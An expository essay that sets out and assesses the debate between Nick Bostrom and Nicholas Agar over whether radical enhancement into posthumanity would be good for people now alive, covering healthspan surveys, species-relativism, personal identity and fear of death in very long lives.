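# Nicholas Agar and Nick Bostrom on whether becoming posthuman would be good for us

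## What the dispute is about

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nicholas Agar disagree about whether becoming posthuman would be good for a human being. To become posthuman is to acquire health, intellect or emotional powers far beyond anything people can reach today. Bostrom, who is Swedish and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University for many years, thinks it could be very good for most people now alive. Agar, Professor of Ethics at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, thinks human beings have reason to stop well short of it.

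Their disagreement belongs to a wider debate about transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to end ageing and greatly increase people's mental and physical powers. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, as Sorgner notes in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom described a range of views on enhancement, with transhumanists at one end and "bioconservatives" at the other. He says transhumanists favour wide access to enhancement technologies and want individuals to have broad freedom to choose which to use. In *Whereto Transhumanism?* (2007), Agar counted Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, Bill McKibben and Jeremy Rifkin among the prominent bioconservatives, who want to keep us and our near descendants human.

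In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Agar defended parents who use reproductive technology to enhance their future children, so long as the enhancements widen the children's choice of life plans. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of Agar's later work describes this early position and how few cautions he attached to it. Agar still accepts a good deal of enhancement but objects to a very large amount of it, so a reader needs to know where he and Bostrom each draw the line.

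### Posthuman capacities and radical enhancement

Authors have used the word "posthuman" in very different senses. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, ties it to three "general central capacities":

- Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body.
- Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the ability to understand and appreciate music, humour, spirituality or mathematics.
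- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feelings to events and to other people.

A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a capacity that greatly exceeds the most that any living person could attain without new technology. Somebody of ordinary intelligence and temperament who stayed fully healthy and active for three centuries would therefore qualify. Bostrom does not claim that his list of these capacities is complete or that its members are sharply distinct, and he grants that cognition and emotion overlap.

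He then defends two theses. The first is that some posthuman "modes of being" would be very good. A mode of being is a set of capacities and other general parameters of a life. The second is that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. Bostrom allows that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and that some individuals might not benefit from becoming posthuman. He calls a mode of being good in the sense that money or health is good. Money can get its owner robbed and murdered, but it normally makes a life go better across a wide range of circumstances.

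Agar instead distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013) he endorses moderate enhancement, which improves a person's important traits but keeps them "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, collects benchmarks for what is currently possible from Agar's earlier book *Humanity's End* (2010): the intellect of Albert Einstein, the sprinting of Usain Bolt, and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Parents who modified a child's genes to give her Einstein's intellect would be enhancing her moderately. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of Agar's radical cases, including running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for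 a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more creatively than anyone does now. For Agar, only the resulting level matters, whether the change comes through genes, implants or the environment.

Agar admits that the boundary between moderate and radical enhancement is vague. Blackford imagines a runner who uses a drug to cover 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, compared with Bolt's record of 9.58. People could argue about whether that improvement is moderate or radical. But if internal technology gave a runner the speed and acceleration of a cheetah, the enhancement would clearly be radical. Agar's argument is aimed at clear cases like this, so the vagueness weakens it only slightly.

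The two vocabularies mostly pick out the same changes, but they differ over old age. Calment lived to 122, but Bostrom observes that she had lost much of her youthful vigour long before then, and so did not have a healthspan of 122 years. He starts from the premise that some people already remain quite healthy, active and productive until about 70. A person who kept the body and mind of a thirty-year-old until 120 and then died would therefore have a strong claim to be posthuman in Bostrom's sense. Yet she would have lived no longer than Calment, so her enhancement would be moderate in Agar's sense, at least in length of life.

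A larger difference is that Bostrom's definition concerns only capacities, whereas Agar adds a claim about species. In *Humanity's End*, he says that radical enhancement will probably produce beings outside the human species (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Species-Relativist Argument*, 2011). He means this biologically. According to Falao's master's thesis on the book, *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (2016), Agar defines humans as members of *Homo sapiens*, and a species as a group of populations whose members can breed successfully with one another and are reproductively isolated from everyone else.

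It is not obvious how becoming cleverer or longer-lived could take anyone out of a species defined this way. Agar expects the barrier to interbreeding to be more psychological than physical. He imagines someone from our time travelling to a posthuman future and posting an honest dating profile, which would have to compete with those of people far ahead in intellect, creativity and maturity. He predicts that the traveller and the posthumans would find each other unappealing. If the two groups never want to have children together, they are reproductively isolated, even if their chromosomes would allow it.

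This prediction about attraction fits some enhancements better than others. A woman who ages very slowly but otherwise resembles her neighbours gives them no clear reason to lose interest in her, though she may well be posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Bronstein raises another difficulty: if most reproduction one day takes place in a laboratory dish, two people's willingness to mate will be weak evidence of whether they belong to the same species. The claim still matters to Agar's case because he goes on to argue that members of one species may properly value things that have no value for members of another, a view he calls species-relativism. Bostrom's two theses do not depend on whether posthumans remain members of *Homo sapiens*, and a person could meet his definition either way.

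### Which objections Bostrom answers

People oppose posthumanity for many reasons, and Bostrom sorts the reasons into five levels, which he numbers from zero:

- Level 0, "It can't be done": creating posthumans is impossible and will remain so.
- Level 1, "It is too difficult/costly": the attempt would be too risky, expensive or distracting. Medical side-effects belong here, as does the worry that research would draw money away from more important needs.
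- Level 2, "It would be too bad for society": success would bring inequality, discrimination, or conflict between humans and posthumans.
- Level 3, "Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives": even a successful posthuman would have a less valuable life than a human being can have.
- Level 4, "We couldn't benefit": posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, and it would still be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

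Bostrom answers only the objections that posthuman lives would be worse and that we could not benefit from becoming posthuman. He sets aside objections about feasibility, cost and social effects, which rest on empirical claims. Someone might reject the first objection he answers and still accept the second. A banker with three young children might believe that monks lead better lives than bankers, yet see that taking vows would be bad for him, given who he is and whom he loves. Similarly, a critic may admire posthuman lives but deny that any of us has reason to exchange a human life for one. Agar presses both objections, but his most distinctive arguments concern what human beings have reason to choose, given what they already value.

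Bostrom's restriction leaves out much of what worries Agar. Falao reports that in *Humanity's End*, Agar conjectures that a world in which only some people are radically enhanced could end in a tyranny of posthumans over humans. James, in a review also titled *Humanity's End*, adds that Agar foresees heavy pressure on the unenhanced to follow, and an underclass of those who resist. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), Agar also argues that there could be "post-persons" with a higher moral status than persons, and that it would be bad to create them. A rescuer who could save only one of the two from a burning building would have to choose the post-person. Bostrom assumes that human and posthuman persons would have equal moral status. These concerns are serious for anyone deciding, all things considered, whether to pursue posthumanity, but a posthuman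 life could endanger others and still be excellent for the person living it.

The assumption of equal status also helps clarify what Bostrom means by the value of a life, which is how well it goes for the person living it. Philosophers often call this well-being. Someone who dies at 15 of a painful illness, after years of poverty and isolation, has had a worse life than someone who enjoys eighty years of love, friendship and achievement, even though both people matter equally.

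### Objective and subjective value

Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, which bears directly on this dispute. According to an objective theory, some things are good for people whether or not they would ever want them. For instance, an objectivist might say that understanding the world improves a person's life even if they don't care about understanding it. According to a subjective theory, what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's desires or attitudes.

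An objectivist can hope to rank human and posthuman lives on a single scale. For a subjectivist, the comparison depends on whose attitudes are used as the standard, and enhancement may change those attitudes. Blackford distinguishes three standards that a person deciding whether to be enhanced might apply: her current desires and values, the values she expects to have afterwards, or some set of values with objective authority over her. He finds it plausible that we can only apply our current desires and values, but adds that these usually include some openness to being changed.

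People sometimes want things by mistake, so a subjective theory of value cannot simply say that whatever a person wants is good for her. The dispositional theory of value, which both men associate with the American philosopher David Lewis, is meant to solve this problem. In the version in Bostrom's chapter, a thing is valuable for someone if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes and Bostrom 2007), a set of letters to which Agar replied, contains a version closer to Lewis's own, in which the test is whether she would *desire to desire* the thing under such conditions. The extra step might matter for someone like a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes that he did not.

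In his reply to the letters, Agar gives the example of a drunk woman who says she wants to drive home. If she could fully imagine what drunk driving involves, she would recognise dangers she is overlooking and no longer want to do it. Driving home is therefore not among her values, even though she sincerely says she wants to. The test can also work in the other direction. A man who has only ever heard string quartets through a bad telephone line may have no wish to go to a concert. If he would want to go once he knew what a concert was like and had thought clearly about it, then hearing one is already valuable for him, though he doesn't know it.

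So the theory makes value depend on what people are like, but not on what they happen to want today. This appeals to both sides. Bostrom can say that posthuman goods may be values for us that we have not yet discovered, and Agar can insist that the person doing the imagining must still be a human being, with human limits. They disagree about how much the imagined change may alter the person. Bostrom does not rest his whole case on the theory, however, and presents his theses as compatible with many different views about what value is.

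### The order of the texts

Bostrom first circulated his main statement, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up," in 2006, but Springer did not print it until 2008, in the collection *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity*.

Agar's "Whereto Transhumanism?" came out between those dates, in the May–June 2007 issue of the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. It is a fairly friendly review essay on recent transhumanist books. Agar wrote that opponents of transhumanism tended to argue from caricatures of the technologies more than its supporters did. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whose executive director James Hughes was one of the writers under review, called the essay "generally appreciative" in a notice that May, *H+ and Hughes in Milwaukee Journal-Sentinel and Hastings Center Report* (2007). The journal printed letters from Hughes and Bostrom, with Agar's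 reply, in its September–October issue. In his letter, Bostrom takes up a point from an earlier paper of his that Agar had cited. The exchange overlaps a good deal with the printed chapter but is not a debate about it.

Agar's opposition then hardened. In the 2007 reply he said that he did not think it intrinsically immoral or irrational to try to become posthuman, only that it was not compulsory. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, subtitled *Why We Should Reject Radical Enhancement*, he argues against four advocates: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, Bostrom and Hughes. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, released as an e-book in December 2013 but usually dated 2014, he puts more emphasis on how radical enhancement would affect a person's own way of evaluating experiences and achievements.

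Agar (2025) offers what he calls a "partial retraction" of his earlier view in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*. He predicts that people will settle in space and that moderate enhancement will not be enough for them to survive and thrive there. He now accepts that radical enhancement may be essential for those settlers, though it may remain imprudent and immoral for people who stay on Earth.

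## Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom's two theses are more cautious than they may seem. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, it could be good to become posthuman in at least one way, which may differ from person to person. A composer might benefit from a posthuman ear for music, her brother might benefit only from living three hundred healthy years, and a few of their neighbours might not benefit from becoming posthuman at all.

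The word "could" also limits Bostrom's claim. He assumes that the posthuman has other posthumans for company, in a society that suits them about as well as ours suits us, and that nobody did anything deeply immoral to give her these powers, but he does not predict that such a society will come about. Describing a miserable posthuman therefore does little to refute him. A critic has to show that no posthuman life would be very good, or that a great many of us could not gain from any such life.

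Bostrom thinks the people who deny his claims are the radicals. He argues that his position is only a "conservative extension" of traditional ethics, because we already value healthy years, sharper minds and richer feelings.

### Healthy years

Economists estimate how much people value their own survival from choices such as installing air bags, visiting doctors and demanding extra pay for dangerous work. If workers each want an extra $700 a year to accept an added one-in-10,000 risk of death, they are in effect valuing a life at $7 million, roughly the median American figure in a meta-analysis that Bostrom cites.

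When asked how long they would like to live, however, many people name an age between 85 and 90. Bostrom suspects that they are picturing a frail old age, and he doubts that such answers are reliable. He cites an ABC News poll of 1,000 American adults from October 2005. Only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or older, yet 64% said it would be worth living to 100 if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. It is odd that adding restrictions made a long life more popular. Bostrom suggests that people treat the first question as idle and give a socially approved answer about accepting death, whereas the second feels more like a practical choice.

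A simpler explanation, which also helps Bostrom's case, is that a careful regimen may have led people to imagine a healthier centenarian. ABC News found that 56% of people who thought they were very likely to enjoy a good quality of life at 100 wanted to live that long, compared with 17% of those who thought it unlikely. But the same pollsters also asked about living to 120 through medical breakthroughs, which is closer to a question about posthumanity, and the majority went against Bostrom, with 53% saying no.

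The question about living to 120 did not include a guarantee of good health. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When guaranteed both mental and physical youth, 797 chose 120 or more. When guaranteed only one of the two, about 65% chose 85. The effect was smaller in a second survey of 1,500 people, where about 74% wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57% without it. Since a youthful 120-year-old would have a strong claim to be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, these answers support him more directly than anything in his chapter. Still, they are only stated preferences, and he can hardly trust surveys that favour long life while discounting those that don't.

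Bostrom thinks better evidence comes from people who are already old. For *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients aged 80 to 98. They asked each patient how much of a year in current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. Bostrom reports that 40.8% would give up no time at all, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month of the twelve. Only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so many were unwilling to give up time that they did not find especially pleasant. The relatives and others who made decisions for them tended to underestimate this unwillingness.

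Healthy younger people often predict that they would choose differently. In a survey of Americans published in National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. Bostrom compares old age with paraplegia, which many able-bodied people believe would make life not worth living. Most people who become paraplegic disagree, and he thinks they are the better judges. By the same reasoning, a healthy 90-year-old is a better judge of whether to live to 91 than her 20-year-old self was.

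The hospital study supports a narrower conclusion than Bostrom's thesis. Tsevat and colleagues found that preferences "varied greatly", and 6% of patients would have given up nearly the whole year for two weeks or less of excellent health. They could only include patients well enough to understand the task. More importantly, they asked about one year of life rather than another century. Their findings count against the idea that people have had enough of life by 80 or 90, but we don't know whether people would still want another year at 150, because nobody has lived that long. Bostrom also admits in a footnote that people close to death might judge badly because they fear it irrationally.

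### Sharper minds and richer feelings

As evidence that people want better cognition, Bostrom points to the money societies spend on education and to people who drink coffee to stay alert. He recognizes that this leaves a gap in his argument, since everyone might want to be slightly cleverer even if nobody wants to be enormously cleverer. He tries to close the gap by observing that gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else, and usually more so, though he admits this is anecdotal. For example, a talented musician tends to spend more time on her music than someone with no ear for it.

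Fame and money partly explain why talented people work on their talents. To set these rewards aside, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no audience. He expects that the most talented prisoners would work on their talents at least as hard as the others. If he is right, further musical gains seem to be worth just as much to someone who is already very musical as to someone who is less so, whereas an extra $100 is worth far less to a millionaire than to a pauper.

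Bostrom then makes a "best judge" argument like that of John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher who held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. People with great abilities know more than the rest of us about what such abilities are like, and they want even greater ones. Bostrom takes this as evidence that greater abilities would be worth having. He finds it implausible that gains in ability would be rewarding throughout the human range but worthless just beyond it.

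Bostrom raises a serious difficulty, again in a footnote. If people become very able mainly through effort, the most able will be those who wanted it most to begin with, and their desire for more may reflect that prior inclination rather than better knowledge. Marathon runners want to run further than most people do, but that is poor evidence that everyone would benefit from running further. The prison example does not remove this problem, because the prisoners bring their existing inclinations with them. Studies of whether people who gained an ability without seeking it then wanted more would help, but Bostrom cites none.

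Emotional enhancement is harder to define, because people disagree about which temperaments are best. Bostrom includes the efforts people make to overcome phobias, control their anger or respond to others with more sympathy. He also thinks there may be valuable emotions that human brains cannot produce. A young child cannot understand romantic love or why adults make such a fuss about it, and we may be in the same position with posthuman feelings. The comparison shows that our failure to imagine a feeling is weak evidence against its value. But it does not give us evidence that posthuman feelings are valuable, because a child can ask adults who have been in love, and we have no posthumans to ask. Bostrom says only that most people could improve a great deal within the human range, and that people would probably want posthuman levels of emotion too if they were possible.

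### From a little more to a great deal more

Suppose a woman would welcome each of a thousand small improvements to her mind. If each one made her life better by the same standard, her life would be better at the end than at the start. So someone who accepts the small steps but rejects the result has to say either that some of the steps would be bad for her or that her standard changes along the way. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that defenders of posthumanity need a universal basis for valuing things, that attempts to provide one fail, and that the idea of posthumanity therefore has no moral force. This seems too strong for healthspan, since most people understand what would be good about another healthy year, but the objection is more troubling for pleasures and thoughts that no human has ever had.

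Bostrom presents his argument as defeasible, meaning further information could overturn it. Even the best human judges are not perfectly rational, perfectly informed or fully acquainted with what they are judging, and they might change their minds if they were closer to that ideal. He accepts that becoming posthuman could turn out not to be valuable even if everybody alive thought it was. He invites critics to look for a mistake, such as an error in the reasoning of very old people who want another year in perfect health. Until someone finds one, he thinks the evidence supports his view.

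### The valley and the ridge

Bostrom has another argument for the existence of very good posthuman lives, and this one does not depend on anybody's preferences. A posthuman could spend its lifespan in more ways than a human could, think a wider range of thoughts, and compose and enjoy a wider range of music. So the range of possible posthuman lives is vastly larger than the range of human ones. Bostrom (2005) drew this as a diagram in *Transhumanist Values*, with a small region for the lives open to animals, a larger one for humans, and a much larger one for posthumans. He asks why the small human region should happen to contain all the best lives.

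In the 2008 chapter, Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage tells the tribe that he has climbed the ridge and seen plains, lakes, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. Bostrom says the tribe can reasonably expect this land to contain enormously valuable resources, even before anybody explores it.

If good posthuman lives are merely rare, a large enough range of possible lives will contain some. For example, if one in every thousand kinds of posthuman life is better than the best human life, someone who sampled ten kinds at random would have about a 1% chance of finding such a life, while someone who sampled ten thousand would almost certainly find one. But if there are none, perhaps because the goods that matter depend on human limits, a larger range does not help. We also can't infer from the size of the range how many of the other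 lives are terrible or how to avoid them. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom recommends careful, incremental exploration, which makes sense if people cannot tell in advance which lives are good and which are terrible.

The tribe also has two advantages over us. First, its sage has seen the land, and its members already know what they can do with timber and fresh water. Second, they can cross the ridge and remain the people they were, while nobody can become posthuman without changing. The argument from size therefore supports the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, but leaves open whether becoming posthuman would be good for any of us.

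### Bloggs and Haydn

Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It doesn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and then he would arguably no longer exist. If his life is worth living, that could be very bad for him, however well things went for the Haydn who replaced him.

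Becoming posthuman need not involve such losses. If a treatment could stop someone's ageing overnight, she might worry that she would die if it failed, but she wouldn't worry that its success would kill her. The philosopher Walter Glannon has argued that lives of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and intentions could not connect a person to a self so far in the future. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries and that enhancement could strengthen their memories. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember what it was like to be small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

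Large changes to intellect or emotion pose a greater threat to identity. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when:

- the person gains or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- the change happens gradually, over a long period;
- she freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
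- she keeps many of her relationships and social connections;
- the change fits her life story and her conception of herself.

Bostrom does not treat these conditions as strictly necessary, and he asks critics not to demand more of technology than they demand of migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. His description of someone becoming posthuman suggests that the condition about relationships may be hard to meet. At first this person's knee stops hurting, she concentrates better and she hears more in music. While still within the human range, she gives up weekends in the pub with her old friends for new friends and more serious conversation. By her 170th birthday she is inventing art forms and speaking a language that can express thoughts no human could have. Each change sounds pleasant, but her old friends might feel they had lost her.

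Bostrom answers worries about identity mainly by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental capacities than she had as an infant and very different emotions, and she has lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. If she is still the same person, someone could also remain the same person while becoming posthuman, provided the change was no more profound. If a stricter standard implies that she is not the same person, growing up disrupts identity too, and we don't think it is bad for a child to grow up. He adds that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune.

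This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large change in a person is bad in itself, but it is less convincing about what an adult stands to lose. A four-year-old has few settled projects and has not spent decades with a husband or wife. Most people don't mind having lost the concerns they had at four, but many would be horrified to learn they would lose their present concerns at fifty.

### Clovers, sleep and promises

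Another objection is that what is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is. A clover would not benefit from growing into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover is doing as well as any plant can. Perhaps humans can likewise flourish only within human ways of life, so posthuman lives are good for posthumans but not for us.

Bostrom answers that people have interests in a fuller sense than plants do, and that these depend partly on what people care about or would care about under certain conditions. A clover "needs" water only in the sense that it needs water to function, much as a clock needs winding. People also have no single function. A farmer may also be a mother and a singer, and she may later become a shopkeeper. While she farms, she ought to look after her crops, but that gives her no reason to remain a farmer. Similarly, humans have a reason to sleep because they need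 sleep. A posthuman who didn't need it would have no such reason, and our present need gives us no reason to avoid becoming like her.

This is convincing about sleep, which most of us value because we feel terrible without it. But a father who loves his daughter would not be reassured to hear that after some treatment he would no longer love her and so would have no reason to miss her. His love gives him a reason to refuse the treatment. Bostrom recognises that people can have interests like this, which give them reason not to change in ways that would remove those interests. He doubts only that human nature gives everyone the same ones.

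Bostrom develops the point with the example of Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central preferences, including her preference that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might bring him health and understanding and still be bad for him overall, because it would break the commitment that matters most to him. In a footnote, Bostrom extends this to Mr Bloggs's commitments to himself. If he has a firm and well-considered wish not to become posthuman, or has sworn never to do so, then becoming posthuman could perhaps be bad for him for that reason alone.

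Bostrom treats Mr Bloggs as a special case. He says that most commitments are compatible with being posthuman, and that a posthuman could often fulfil them better. That seems right for finishing a book or caring for a sick friend. But allowing the exception makes his claim about "most" people depend on what they value. If most people, after careful thought, firmly wished to stay human, Bostrom's own reasoning would give them grounds to do so. We can't tell from the surveys how many people are like this, because they recorded quick answers over the telephone, not considered wishes.

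### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a future in which superintelligent machines have made human effort unnecessary and human nature is "fully malleable". He asks what would then give life meaning. In 2008 he briefly answered the worry that posthumans would find everything too easy by saying they could take on harder challenges. That answer is weaker if machines can do the harder things better too. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom suggests immense pleasure, beauty and artificial challenges might make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, which we would need to know to judge whether they make up for enough of the loss.

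Bostrom also gives more weight to the feeling that a very different life would not be ours. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about the book, he said that if you keep improving the present world, the result eventually stops looking attractive, and imagining it can feel like contemplating "somebody else's life". He thought such a future might require people to give up some of their values, but he called himself "ultimately optimistic" that it could contain a wonderful kind of existence.

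Bostrom's view of long life has hardly changed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch superintelligence. He supposes that it could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He rejects the view that a person is like a cup that about seventy years will fill, and he cites the same hospital patients as before. But he now models the possibility that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. At the rate he takes from health economics, and ignoring any preference for having good things sooner, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

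## Agar's case for judging by human values

Bostrom bases his case on things people already want, such as healthy years and sharper minds. Agar agrees, and Blackford quotes him as writing in *Humanity's End* that longer lives and greater abilities are "certainly the objects of human desires". But Agar thinks that increasing them very greatly might mean losing other things we value. He wants human beings to judge that trade-off by human values, even if posthumans would look back on it with delight.

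### Species-relativism

Species-relativism is the idea that species can properly differ in what they value. Bronstein illustrates it with chimpanzees, who pick lice out of one another's hair and use sticks to eat ants out of logs. Few humans take great joy in either activity, but chimpanzees aren't mistaken to value them. Agar thinks humans and posthumans might differ in a similar way, though he allows that different species may share some experiences, such as pain.

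This resembles cultural relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the culture of the person making it. A cultural relativist might say that female genital cutting is wrong in one society and permissible in another. Agar rejects that view. According to Falao, Agar thinks species differ more deeply than cultures do because their members have different biologies. People often reject cultural relativism because they believe biology shapes morality, and Agar says they should therefore be open to the idea that different biologies produce different moralities. He contrasts morality with chemistry. Posthumans might discover chemical truths that we cannot, which would be true for us too. But he thinks the wrongness of murder depends partly on how competent human judges reliably react to it, so beings with a different psychology might have different moral truths.

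Agar says that species-relativism justifies rejecting radical enhancement, but he leaves out some of the steps. In 2011 the philosopher John Danaher filled them in on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not. (Danaher supplied this premise, which he presumes Agar is relying on.)
2. Members of one species may properly value things that have no value for members of another. (This is Agar's own statement of species-relativism, almost word for word.)
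3. Radical enhancement may lead to beings who are not human. (Agar argues for this in his second chapter.)
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of living have no value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

The word "may" is a problem in the last step because a policy that may turn out badly may also turn out very well, and people usually weigh the two possibilities against each other. Agar avoids this problem by appealing to the precautionary principle. Roughly, if an activity might have a particularly bad result, even an unlikely one, we should not pursue it unless its supporters can show that the result will not happen. Danaher therefore revises his first premise so that humans should also avoid anything that might fail to promote their values.

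The revised premise is so demanding that, taken literally, it would forbid people to have children, who might grow up to despise everything their parents care about. Danaher points out that anyone using the precautionary principle has to specify which harms count, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should do in response, and he thinks Agar has more work to do here. A posthuman tyranny would plainly be a harm. It is less clear that we should take precautions against experiences that merely have no value for us, since the chimpanzees' enjoyment of ants does us no damage.

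Danaher also asks why we shouldn't adopt a point of view from which posthuman life is valuable, as an emigrant may come to love the music of a new country. Agar answers that the boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between cultures. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether radical enhancement would take people across the species boundary, and on why crossing it would be bad.

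### Would radically enhanced people still be human?

Agar expects radically enhanced people and ordinary humans to stop wanting children together, which would make them separate species on the definition he uses. One objection is that genetic engineering makes such definitions obsolete. Scientists can already put fish genes into tomatoes, and they could put the same genes into people. Agar replies that biologists assign organisms to species by what happens in nature, regardless of what scientists might one day do in a laboratory. This reply is awkward for him because his own prediction is about people whom technology has altered.

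Blackford doubts that the barriers would be greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or social classes. He suggests that people who don't age might mostly marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, but some would probably still have children with people who do age. Enhancements that changed people's bodies and facial expressions might create a stronger barrier.

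More importantly, Blackford argues that Agar's case depends little on the claim about species. Agar worries that very long lives would make people fearful, weaken their attachments and threaten their identities. People who still had children with their unenhanced neighbours could suffer all these harms, and a new species could avoid them.

Agar's own conclusion supports Blackford. Falao quotes a passage near the end of *Humanity's End* about a slow, collective path to radical enhancement. Agar accepts that after many generations this path could produce beings who are not properly human. But he says people on it could still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens "in ways compatible with human values". If so, the harm of radical enhancement comes from breaking the bonds between people, not from leaving the species. Agar thinks sudden changes are much more likely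 to break those bonds.

### The objective and anthropocentric ideals

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar distinguishes between evaluating an enhancement by how much it increases a capacity (the objective ideal) and judging it by human standards (the anthropocentric ideal). Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) attributes the objective ideal to Kurzweil and the transhumanist philosopher Max More, and the anthropocentric ideal to Agar. Blackford finds the word "objective" confusing, because the size of a gain is different from whether anyone is obliged to value it.

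Agar thinks the size of a gain is relevant. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre between the external and internal goods of an activity. Prize money and fame are external goods of chess, which people can also get in other ways. Internal goods, such as the satisfaction of gradually learning to see what is happening on the board, are more closely tied to playing chess. A greater capacity usually brings more external goods but may bring fewer internal ones.

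Agar's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Deep Blue held 700,000 games in its memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. If a surgeon put a chip with these powers into a player's brain, she could compete with Deep Blue on equal terms, and by the objective ideal this would be an enormous improvement. But Agar argues that she would miss out on what Kasparov had when he developed his talent over many years. If every player had the same chip, he thinks, the game would lose its point.

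The reviewer replies that players with chips could still be ingenious, unless the chips contained every possible game. Someone in the eighteenth century might have made the same complaint about modern computers, but it is hard to believe that computers would have made Descartes' mathematical genius less valuable to him. If our descendants find our hardest problems boring, the reviewer expects them to find harder ones.

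The example also seems to show less about radical enhancement than Agar needs. A moderate enhancement, such as a chip that turned a beginner into an ordinary grandmaster overnight, would also deprive her of years of learning. But someone whose understanding of chess slowly grew beyond Kasparov's might have even more of the internal goods. Agar describes the loss from getting a result without the activity that normally produces it, and this can happen at any level of ability.

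He has another argument that does depend on the level. We enjoy watching athletes partly because we can imagine being in their place, and Agar thinks this works only if their minds and bodies are similar enough to ours. A used car can cover 1,500 metres faster than the best runner, but we would rather watch the runner. Falao answers that many people enjoy horse racing and dog racing without identifying with the animals. This shows that spectators can enjoy a sport without identifying with the competitors, but not that they would lose nothing if every athlete were posthuman. In any case, the loss is mainly to the spectators. A posthuman runner could have other posthumans to watch her, as Bostrom assumes.

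### Fear of death in very long lives

People who did not age could still die in accidents, and they would have far more life to lose. Agar predicts in *Humanity's End* that the fear of death might "completely dominate" their lives. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, describe his example of driving to the cinema. He says these people would have to find the film over a hundred times better than we do for the trip to be as easy a decision.

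Suppose the drive carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Someone with 40 years left to live loses about two minutes of life on average by going, a small loss for a good film. Someone with 4,000 years left loses about three and a half hours, which is longer than most films. Agar expects people in this position to give up skiing, snorkelling and climbing, and to "retreat from the world".

Bhattacharya and Simpson reply that people do not treat tiny risks this way. If they did, the young would be the most cautious, since they have the most to lose, but surveys find that people become less willing to take risks as they age. Most drivers also think they are safer than average. The Notre Dame reviewer notes that many young people do dangerous things, and can imagine one of them preferring a short, exciting life to three hundred dull years. Blackford notes that de Grey, who shares Agar's prediction,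 admits he is afraid of driving, but Blackford suspects this is a personal quirk.

The comparison between young and old is imperfect, because old people are also easier to injure, but it suggests that having more to lose is not enough to make people timid. Bhattacharya and Simpson add that a perfectly rational person would also consider how much they would miss by staying indoors for centuries. And since any realistic treatment would probably need repeating, anyone who found the fear unbearable could stop and begin to age again. Agar's prediction is therefore hardly a reason to refuse the treatment, though it does give people reason to watch for this problem.

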